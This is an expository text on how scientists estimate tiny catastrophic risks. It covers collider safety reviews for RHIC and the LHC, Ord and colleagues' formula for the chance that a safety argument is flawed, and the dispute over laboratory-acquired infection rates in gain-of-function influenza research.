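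Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a different defence, which compared collider risks with the risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years and might kill everyone, so the natural extinction risk from such impacts is perhaps 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year. On this view, a smaller artificial risk is acceptable. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die naturally. He acknowledged that many thoughtful people find the comparison reasonable.

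Kent did not judge whether theory alone was enough to show that RHIC was safe, but he warned that theory and natural evidence are not fully independent, since the bounds depend on assumptions about strangelets. If the theory were wrong, the bounds might be wrong too, so multiplying the two small probabilities would exaggerate the safety of the experiment. He thought more research beforehand, perhaps with a cautious series of early runs, could have reduced the bounds substantially.

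### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN designed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, to collide protons at seven times the energy of any earlier machine. By then, some theorists had weakened part of the 1999 case by proposing that space has extra dimensions, too small to notice, in which gravity becomes much stronger at short distances. If so, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes, which the Brookhaven panel's estimate of gravity had seemed to rule out for any foreseeable accelerator.

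*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the safety argument changed in response. The first CERN review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* by Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003), argued that any black holes would evaporate almost instantly. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes emit radiation, and a microscopic one would lose all its mass this way. Most physicists accept the prediction, but nobody had directly observed the radiation.

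CERN commissioned an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), which restated the argument from nature. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

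The difference in speed between natural and artificial products matters for black holes as it did for strangelets. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined it by assuming that Hawking was wrong and black holes never evaporate. Most would form with an electric charge. A charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both is good evidence that such objects are harmless. But a neutral one made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, whereas a slow one made at the LHC might stay, so the Earth's survival gives no assurance about neutral black holes made at the LHC.

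Giddings and Mangano closed this gap with white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. They are so dense that even a neutral black hole would stop inside them. The argument depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary form:

- If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to do any harm before the Sun dies.
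- If it is above about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars within their known lifetimes of a billion years or more.

The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. The analysis also uses pessimistic assumptions throughout, with the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible in the stars. It allows for the magnetic fields that shield dense stars from some cosmic rays.

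The later safety argument is much stronger than the earlier one because it still holds if physicists are wrong about black hole evaporation, although changing the argument may look like a search for any reason to go ahead. The later argument depends on other physics, such as how quickly a black hole absorbs matter. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Giddings and Mangano answered only some of the objections that the critic Rainer Plaga had raised before the LHC was due to start.

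For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues could use results from RHIC. The particles leaving its collisions matched those expected from a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees, far hotter than a strangelet could withstand. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are close in size to iron, also fitted this furnace model, which supported the Brookhaven panel's decision to use iron as a substitute for gold. The LHC would be at least as hot and would pack protons and neutrons less densely, so it should be less likely to make strangelets. Physicists also planned to check the model with the LHC's first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions. This resembles the cautious start Kent had wanted, but the RHIC evidence existed only because Brookhaven had already run the experiment whose safety was in question.

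### When only survivors can look back

The bound on vacuum decay is subject to a selection effect that the white dwarf argument avoids. If the vacuum had decayed nearby, nobody would be here to notice. Observers would therefore find a record of survival even if catastrophes were common and most inhabited planets had perished.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered an extreme case in which vacuum decay typically sterilises a region of the universe every 10,000 years. Our survival would not rule this out, since we might live in a very lucky region. They therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on our survival.

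Other planets provide evidence about the risk from black holes and strangelets. We know that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, because we would still detect its gravitational pull on the other planets. This evidence avoids the selection bias in evidence from Earth's own survival, unless a planet's collapse would also have destroyed the Earth, for example by throwing out more strangelets. Evidence from planets around other stars, and from stars more than ten billion years old, reduces this problem.

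Vacuum decay needs another approach because its effects would travel at the speed of light, so we could not see it happen elsewhere before it reached us. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed. If τ is the average time between catastrophes at a given place, the chance that the place survives for a time t is e^(−t/τ). They multiplied this chance by an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang. If τ is short, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were below 1.1 billion years, an observer would have less than a 0.1% chance of being on a planet that formed this late. They concluded that such catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years.

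In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent objected that a planet's formation date is usually not evidence about these risks. A danger such as an asteroid impact can only destroy a planet that already exists, so early and late planets have the same chance of surviving to any given age. The objection is right for most of the scenarios, but not for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region whether or not it contained a planet. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They keep the formation-date argument for vacuum decay and use evidence from planets and stars for the collider scenarios that Kent's objection affects.

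Tegmark and Bostrom then used their result to bound the risk from accelerators. They took from the Brookhaven review the claim that nature triggers any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, which gave them a yearly risk below 10⁻¹². Kent disputed this step too. He wrote that under the review's more cautious assumptions, natural events might outnumber artificial ones by only ten to one, and that nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with 10⁻¹². His objection is sound, because a very small bound requires at least as much confidence in every assumption behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg also raised this difficulty about the collider reports.

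### Reviewers and courts

Critics have also complained that the laboratories chose the people who judged them. Brookhaven's director appointed the 1999 panel. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 report worked in its theory division, and the fifth was at an institute in Moscow. The 2003 group was more independent, with only one of its six members listed at CERN. Dar and his co-authors had mixed incentives. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that a delay at RHIC could have benefited CERN, but CERN was also planning similar experiments.

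The president of CERN's governing council asked for an independent opinion on the 2008 work. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* came from a five-member panel that included the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, but the committee advises CERN's council, so it was not an outside body. Another panel member, Peter Braun-Munzinger, had used the furnace model to calculate strangelet production, and the Brookhaven panel had cited his results. People qualified to check such calculations have often worked on them.

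John Ellis, who is named first on the 2008 report, later told *Physics World* that the reviews had no scientific motivation and called their result a "foregone conclusion". Kent had used the same phrase seven years earlier to warn against using risk analysis to justify a decision already made. Ellis's remark doesn't make the astronomy wrong, and publication allowed outsiders such as Kent to find mistakes, which secrecy had prevented at Los Alamos. But the criticism of the Brookhaven report came after the report had helped to win approval.

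*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) reported that no suit against the LHC had reached a ruling on whether the collider was safe. Wagner, who had failed to stop RHIC through lawsuits, sued in Hawaii with Luis Sancho in 2008 to prevent the LHC from starting. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. CERN also has legal immunity in its host countries, France and Switzerland.

A judge who did reach that question would have trouble finding a neutral expert. Johnson points out that every potential witness has a stake, either in a scientific career or in surviving. He proposes that judges instead assess how likely the safety work is to have gone wrong. They could ask whether the theory is well founded, whether the calculations may contain errors, and whether the reviewers were careless or biased. A court can investigate much of this without deciding the physics.

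### How close the natural process must be

Natural evidence can bound an experiment's risk only if a similar enough process has already occurred in nature, and the similarity must extend to what happens afterwards. For vacuum decay, the match is nearly complete, because a bubble of new vacuum would spread regardless of the speed of the particles that started it. Black holes made by cosmic rays would move too fast to be comparable to those made in a collider, unless a white dwarf or neutron star stopped them.

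For strangelets, natural collisions provide weaker evidence of safety as colliders become more powerful. Dar and colleagues calculated that their safety margin would be about 53,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the LHC, which have about 30 times the energy of those at RHIC. With a similar number of collisions, a bound of one in fifty million becomes roughly one in a thousand. Dar and colleagues advised improving the bound or relying more on theory. If iron is as good as lead at making strangelets, for instance, the number of relevant natural collisions rises by a factor of about 10¹¹.

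Tegmark and Bostrom excluded disasters that become possible only after people develop a particular technology, such as nuclear war or the release of engineered microorganisms. Advanced AI belongs in the same category and has no natural precedent, so this method gives no upper bound below 1 on the probability that it causes a catastrophe.

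## The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong

Every bound in the collider reviews depends on the reasoning that produced it. In a 2008 talk at Oxford, Michelangelo Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* was the chance that a particular white dwarf would still exist if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. That figure is right only if Mangano correctly understood the star, the cosmic rays and the black holes, and the chance that he was wrong about at least one of them must be far higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

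Argument failure is the possibility that the reasoning behind a published probability is wrong in its theory, model or arithmetic. Ord and colleagues showed how to include this possibility in a risk estimate, using the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as their test case.

### The formula

Let X be the catastrophe, let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound, and let ¬A mean that it is not. Then

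P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the terms are:

- P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure that a safety report publishes.
- P(A), the probability that the argument is sound.
- P(¬A), the probability that the argument is flawed, which is 1 − P(A).
- P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. It is usually well below 1, since a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

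Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and we think a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, at one in a thousand. The total is

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the scientists refined their calculation and reported one in a trillion instead, the total would hardly change.

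Calling the catastrophe impossible sets P(X|A) to zero but does not change the other terms in the formula. Bethe and Batzel both called igniting the atmosphere impossible. CERN's chief science officer told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that the laboratory instructed its officials to say the probability of disaster was zero rather than very small.

For an ordinary risk, a flaw in the argument could as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure as that it is higher. But a figure of one in a billion can barely fall and could rise a great deal, so allowing for mistakes should raise it. By the same reasoning, allowing for mistakes should make us less confident in an argument that catastrophe is almost certain. Lotteries are an exception. If you misunderstand how a lottery works, your mistake is no more likely to favour your ticket than anyone else's, so you can keep your estimate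 of a one in a billion chance of winning.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide argument failure into three kinds, which they illustrate with the path of an asteroid. A forecast needs a theory of gravity. It also needs a model, which gives the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved and leaves out those that hardly matter. Then somebody has to calculate the path. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation,

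P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If each of the three stages of a safety argument has a 1% chance of failure, the argument as a whole has about a 3% chance of failing. A theory is adequate if it is accurate enough for its purpose. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is wrong in places but adequate for calculating the paths of most asteroids.

Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was incomplete. Nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet from inside. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the error was in the model, since the designers understood the physics but left out a reaction. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Such errors can stay hidden for a long time. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java library went unnoticed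 for nine years because it appeared only with very long lists.

A precaution against one kind of failure may do nothing about another. The exaggerated quantities in LA-602, for example, could not make up for any process left out of the analysis. Proof checkers, programs that verify every step of a formal proof, can nearly eliminate calculation errors, but they cannot check whether the definitions describe the real world. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) warns that the formal version may not even match what the mathematician meant.

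Ord thought theory was the weak point in the LHC safety argument. He first said so in a 2008 post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*. He wrote that physicists already knew that relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together, and were spending more than three billion euros on a machine to study the conditions where they conflict. This makes it hard to trust a safety calculation that assumes current theory. The criticism applies less strongly to the white dwarf argument, which considers several possible versions of gravity and checks them against real stars.

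### How often scientific arguments fail

Ord and colleagues began their estimate of P(¬A), the chance that an argument is wrong, with retractions. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about one paper in 16,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treated this estimate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

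Ord and colleagues also estimated how often people make arithmetic mistakes. Studies of hospitals implied that 1–2% of drug administrations involved a wrong dose, even though a mistake could kill the patient. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. They assumed that risk analysts do better than hospital staff, though not by many orders of magnitude, and considered one mistake in a thousand simple calculations a reasonable guess.

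AI systems can now check papers in bulk. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect the results or their interpretation. Human experts confirmed 83% of a sample of the flagged mistakes. The checker also missed 40% of the errors that researchers had planted in other papers, so the true number may be higher. In mathematics, *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) reports an automated check of more than 65,000 papers, which found errors in 3.6% to 13.6% of them, depending on the field, including seven papers by Leonhard Euler.

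Physicists' measurements are less reliable than their stated margins of error suggest. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If errors follow the usual bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than five standard deviations less than once in a million comparisons. Differences that large were up to 100,000 times more common.

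None of these rates applies directly to a safety report on a collider, which far more people examine than an average paper. However, *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled experiments in which expert reviewers missed major errors and recommended the papers anyway. A flawed argument often still has a correct conclusion. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes converting published papers in economics and computing into a form that a proof checker can verify. The work had exposed several incorrect proofs but no fatal mistakes, and the theorems were true and had other proofs. Similarly, correcting the Brookhaven panel's error about black holes made the figure even more reassuring. These cases support a low value for P(X|¬A), but they don't reduce P(¬A).

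### What the formula implies for the colliders

The supernova argument put an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year on the risk from strangelets at RHIC. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. The published figure would then account for most of the total risk only if the yearly chance of catastrophe, given a flawed argument, were below about one in 1.5 million.

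They also took Tegmark and Bostrom's work on selection effects as proof that the RHIC safety argument contained a real flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The risk still came out very low after the flaw was corrected, but the correction depends on a complicated model of when planets formed, which introduces new possible errors.

"Probing the Improbable" examines what someone would have to believe to accept the risk from the LHC. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are alive, the probability of destroying the Earth must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flaw in the safety case is one in 10,000, which the paper considers optimistic, then P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given a flaw, must be below 0.15%. The paper found no plausible set of numbers that met the limit without substantial further argument. A limit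 of one expected death would be a thousand times stricter.

Ord and colleagues concluded that the 2008 LHC safety report should not be treated as final, and that people from outside theoretical physics should help estimate the missing numbers. They did not conclude that the LHC was dangerous.

### Why independence matters

An extra safety argument helps if it can still hold when the others fail. Giddings and Mangano built their case this way. Their evidence from dense stars is needed only if black holes neither evaporate nor keep an electric charge. Ord and colleagues praised this structure.

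Suppose each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. In the right-hand column of the table, a tenth of that chance comes from an assumption that all the arguments share.

| Number of arguments | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

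A second independent argument would cut the risk from argument failure in the earlier example from one in a million to one in a billion. If the two arguments shared an assumption, the risk would fall only to one in ten million, and a hundred more arguments relying on that assumption would barely reduce it further.

The same error often gets through several checks. In 2007, one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, a mistake that had also got through four engineering reviews. If the reviews had been independent and each had a 90% chance of catching the mistake, the chance of it getting through all four would have been 1 in 10,000.

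Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, measured the same effect by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Eleven AI reviewing set-ups caught between 30 and 71 errors each, and 93 between them. If their misses had been independent, we would expect about 0.015 errors to escape all eleven, but seven did. In all seven, Litvak had deleted information that a reader would need. This is worrying for safety arguments because Castle Bravo also went wrong through an omission.

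Using different systems still helped a great deal, but running the same model again found nothing new. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports a similar limit in mathematics, where the combined results of eight runs of a single checking method missed about 40% of the known errors in a set of papers.

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that scientists try to derive the same risk from different theories. They also suggest a blue team, which tries to assess the risk objectively, and a red team, which tries to show that the danger is real. The teams would criticize each other's work and revise their estimates over several rounds. If a method also predicts smaller, more frequent accidents, researchers can test it against the record of those accidents. Ord and colleagues believe that such steps could often cut the chance of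 error by several orders of magnitude. That seems achievable only if the teams have different assumptions as well as different members, and the collider reviews showed that qualified people with no connection to the project are hard to find.

### Guessing the risk after a failure

P(X|¬A) is the weakest input to the formula because nobody can measure it, so somebody has to guess. In the example that gave a total of one in a million, raising the guess from one in a thousand to one in ten increases the total to one in 10,000, while lowering it to one in a million reduces the total to two in a billion. These two totals differ by a factor of 50,000. Showing that P(X|¬A) is below 0.15% would take about 2,000 failed safety arguments without a disaster, by the 3/n rule. Even that record would have a selection effect, because nobody would be alive to record a case in which the Earth was destroyed.

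Critics made this objection soon after the paper appeared, in the comments on Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009). One reader, Rob Adams, invented the "pencilet": if you drop a pencil fast enough, all the matter in the universe turns into pencil. He gave physicists a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong to dismiss this, and pencilets a one-in-ten chance of being real if the physicists were wrong. With six billion people alive, dropping a pencil then causes 60,000 expected deaths. (Adams made it "in the millions", a small addition to the evidence on calculation errors.)

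Ord and colleagues had already argued in their paper that nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This doesn't fully answer the pencilet example, which Adams designed to make dropping the pencil more dangerous than not dropping it. A better answer is that his one-in-ten figure is absurd. When an argument fails, we return roughly to what we would have believed without it, and nobody had any reason to believe in pencilets.

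Black holes at the LHC were more credible than that, because published theories predicted them, though only theories with extra dimensions. If those theories are wrong, the collider probably makes no black holes, so finding an error in the physics can lower the estimated risk as well as raise it.

*Small Theories and Large Risks* (Ćirković, 2012) examines improbable theories that predict a catastrophe with high probability. This suggests estimating P(X|¬A) less arbitrarily by listing the rival theories, multiplying the probability of each by the risk it predicts, and adding the results. The sum still omits any theory that nobody has thought of.

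Several critics complained that the method could block useful research. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, wrote that people who invoke unspecified dangers to close colliders do science a disservice. *Why the world won't end, part 8*, a blog post from America's Future, says the LHC could reveal physics needed to prevent a later calamity. That possibility is as speculative as the danger, but it has to count too. The chance that something unknown might go wrong is a reason to stop an experiment only if there is also reason to think that running it is riskier than not running it.

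The formula is more useful for testing a very small published figure than for producing a new one. Anyone who claims a risk of one in a billion must be prepared to argue that P(¬A) × P(X|¬A) is also below one in a billion. Most safety reports have not tried to do this, which is clear even without an exact value for the product. Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning may be flawed. But even if there is a 90% chance that it is flawed and that the report's figure should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% chance raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

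*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that "Pascal's mugging", a related objection to taking small risks seriously, is beside the point for AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". In Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so enormous that even a minute chance of it outweighs the money. The objection is that if tiny probabilities count, people could forbid almost anything by describing a sufficiently terrible result. When the estimated probability is much higher, allowing for a flawed argument can raise or lower it. Suppose a forecast puts the risk at 10%, but its reasoning has an even chance of being wrong. The total risk is 5.5% if the risk is 1% when the reasoning is wrong, and 15% if it is 20%.

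## Accident records and the dispute over dangerous virus research

Workers in virus laboratories sometimes accidentally infect themselves, and the rate of these infections can be a first step in estimating how often a laboratory virus would start a pandemic. The collider reviews had to rely on theory and astronomy because no collider has ever had a small version of the accident its critics feared.

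Scientists first argued over such estimates in connection with H5N1 bird flu, which has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. In the early 2010s, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Work that gives a pathogen new abilities is called gain-of-function research. Its supporters hoped to learn which natural strains might cause the next pandemic. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

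### From laboratory infections to expected deaths

Two months later, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a centre for health security, defended the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They used an illustrative calculation that multiplied three quantities.

The first was the rate of laboratory infections. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories working with the most tightly regulated pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3 (BSL3), the second-highest level of containment. Those laboratories operated for a combined 2,044 years, so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

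One simulation estimated a 10–20% chance that an infected worker would start an outbreak that nobody could contain, and simpler models gave estimates from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the 5–60% range by the 0.2% chance of a worker infection gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

The last quantity was the number of deaths. Past influenza pandemics infected 24–38% of the world's population, which was about seven billion when Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote. They assumed that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected, and estimated 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. Their final result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

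The low end of the death toll contains an arithmetic error, since 1% of 24% of seven billion is about 17 million. The expected toll of 2,000 is still roughly right, because 0.01% of 17 million is 1,700.

Most of the range comes from the fatality rate, which varies by a factor of 60, and the chance of onward spread, which varies by a factor of 12. Only the infection rate came directly from accident records. It was based on only four infections, so a standard 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.05% to 0.5% per laboratory-year.

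A second record gave a higher risk. Laboratories run by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours of BSL3 work, or about 1% per full-time worker each year. The first record implies only about 0.006% per person, about 170 times lower, partly because it counts everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however little time they spent there.

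Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their result might be too high or too low. Influenza laboratories often have better protection than ordinary BSL3 laboratories, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But the 2,044 laboratory-years also covered laboratories at other safety levels, so the true BSL3 rate was probably above 0.2%.

### Fouchier's 33 billion years

Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that historical averages did not account for the precautions in his laboratory. He started from the same reports, but none of the infections in them involved a virus, so he took the rate to be less than one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then lowered it for each precaution. His team handles the virus only inside airtight cabinets, vaccinates its staff against it and gives antiviral drugs after any possible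 exposure. For a laboratory with ten workers, he estimated less than one infection in a million years.

Fouchier then lowered his estimate of the chance of onward spread for three reasons. A vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, quarantine would cut the worker's contacts from about 100 people to one or none, and the virus was adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years", and called the risk negligible because the Earth is only five billion years old.

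The table compares the two calculations. The last column gives the factor by which each change lowers the estimate.

| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections counted in 2,044 laboratory-years | 4 | fewer than 1 | 4 |
| People per laboratory | about 34, the average | 10 | 3.4 |
| Cabinets, training and similar measures | no adjustment | assumed | 10 |
| Vaccination | no adjustment | 65% effective | 2.9 |
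| Antiviral drugs | no adjustment | 80% effective | 5 |
| **Infection rate per laboratory-year** | **0.2%** | **0.0001%** | **2,000** |
| Less virus given off | no adjustment | assumed | 100 |
| Quarantine | no adjustment | assumed | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | no adjustment | assumed | 2 |
| **Chance of onward spread** | **5–60%** | **0.00025–0.003%** | **20,000** |
| **Both together, per laboratory-year** | **0.01–0.1%** | **2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹¹** | **40 million** |

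The factor of 10 for laboratory precautions and the two factors of 100 together contribute a factor of 100,000 to the 40 million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how effective individual safety measures were, but he considered the values he chose conservative.

### How far the accident record reaches

Lipsitch and Inglesby answered Fouchier in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015). They pointed out that a record with no infections supports an upper bound of 3/n, whereas Fouchier had used 1/n. With 2,044 laboratory-years, the correct bound is 0.15%, only slightly lower than their own figure of 0.2%. Even this bound is too low, because many of the laboratory-years came from laboratories that worked on bacteria. Elsewhere, viruses had infected people in high-containment laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental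 lab-acquired infections* lists three SARS outbreaks that began in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

They also accused Fouchier of counting some precautions twice. Many of the workers in the American record already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so the 0.2% rate partly reflects those protections. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and drugs together would reduce the virus a worker passes on by a factor of five to eight if everything worked, whereas Fouchier had assumed a factor of 100.

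Their most damaging objection is that airtight cabinets and vaccinated workers in one laboratory do not protect people who open a mislabelled tube in another. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff sent material involving anthrax, Ebola and a dangerous bird flu virus out of a high-containment laboratory, believing it was safe.

Such accidents undermine the way Fouchier multiplied his factors, because one mistake can defeat several precautions at once. Suppose one lab infection in a hundred happens in another building, to an unvaccinated worker whom nobody is monitoring. The original 5–60% chance of onward spread applies to that infection, so the overall chance that a lab infection spreads is at least 0.05–0.6%, which is 200 times Fouchier's estimate, even if his precautions work perfectly in the other 99 cases.

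No accident record could confirm numbers as small as his. Showing that a laboratory has less than one infection in a million years would take about three million laboratory-years without one, or over 10,000 years at the number of laboratories in the American data. There is even less evidence on onward spread. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reports that the 11 infections at all safety levels between 2004 and 2010 led to no further cases. That gives an upper bound of 24% on the probability that an infection spreads to others. This excludes the upper part of the 5–60% range for those pathogens, but it is weak evidence about a virus that researchers have altered to spread through the air.

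Fouchier was right that a well-run laboratory should do better than the average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that an assessment should take some account of this. The accident record supports an infection rate of around a few tenths of a percent per laboratory-year for ordinary work, but it cannot show how much safer his laboratory was. A one-in-a-thousand chance that his reasoning was flawed, and that the low estimate of 0.01% was correct instead, would raise the risk to one in ten million per laboratory-year, over 3,000 times his highest figure.

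The difference between the two rates matters more as the number of laboratories grows. Klotz (2015) compared estimates of the chance that at least one infected worker would carry a virus into the community from 30 laboratories. His figures, which correspond to ten years of work, are 45% at the CDC-based rate and 0.03% at Fouchier's.

Fouchier also argued that the next influenza pandemic is far more likely to come from nature, because natural ones arrive about every 30 years. That is a risk of about 3% a year. If each of the 14 laboratories that were making bird flu viruses airborne in 2017 had a 0.01–0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year, their combined risk would be 0.14–1.4% a year. The natural risk would then be about 2 to 20 times larger, which is less than the "orders of magnitude" he claimed.

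The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. Fouchier suggested that a ferret-adapted virus would probably spread poorly among humans, which would make the work safer but a worse guide to natural pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the work should be compared with other influenza research that the same money could fund, most of which could not start a pandemic.

### Why Gryphon reported relative risk

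The US government wanted an independent assessment to inform its decision on the funding pause, so the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, a $1.1 million contract to produce one. The December 2015 draft was 1,001 pages long, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon finished the report in April 2016.

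Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, explained its approach in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (2016). His team measured how much more dangerous research on an altered virus would be than the same research on the natural, or wild-type, virus. Risk added to a chosen baseline in this way is called marginal risk.

NIH had also asked for absolute risk. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that Gryphon could not provide it because too many data were missing. Human error was the main source of danger. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet Gryphon found only one source of error rates measured in biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians, so it took most of its rates from nuclear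 power and aerospace.

The historical record had similar gaps. The United States had no comprehensive system for reporting laboratory accidents and near misses, and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Ritterson and Casagrande wanted a national database like the one for aviation, which lets pilots and airlines report mistakes without being punished.

Missing data affect a relative measure of risk less. If the same people in the same laboratory handle two viruses, their unknown rate of mistakes applies to both and largely cancels out of the comparison. But a tenfold increase could be from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, or from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Ritterson and Casagrande conceded that the lack of absolute numbers left the acceptable level of risk unresolved and distracted from the policy debate.

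*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) nevertheless inferred an absolute probability from Gryphon's work: a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic. The paper doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four on the assumption that a quarter of such research took place in the United States, giving 0.016% to 0.8% a year for the world. Given what Gryphon's staff wrote about their data, these figures are better read as a rough guess than as a bound.

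The doubling has especially weak support because accident reports contain almost no information about people who intend harm. *Gain-of-Function Research*, the ethical analysis that NIH commissioned from the philosopher Michael Selgelid, notes that the risks from such people may be impossible to estimate with confidence.

### From a funding pause to a ban

Federal guidance in 2017 set up special review for experiments that might create pandemic pathogens, and a broader policy followed in 2024. In 2025 an executive order from President Trump suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier rules on 20 July 2026. NIH describes it as the first explicit prohibition in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

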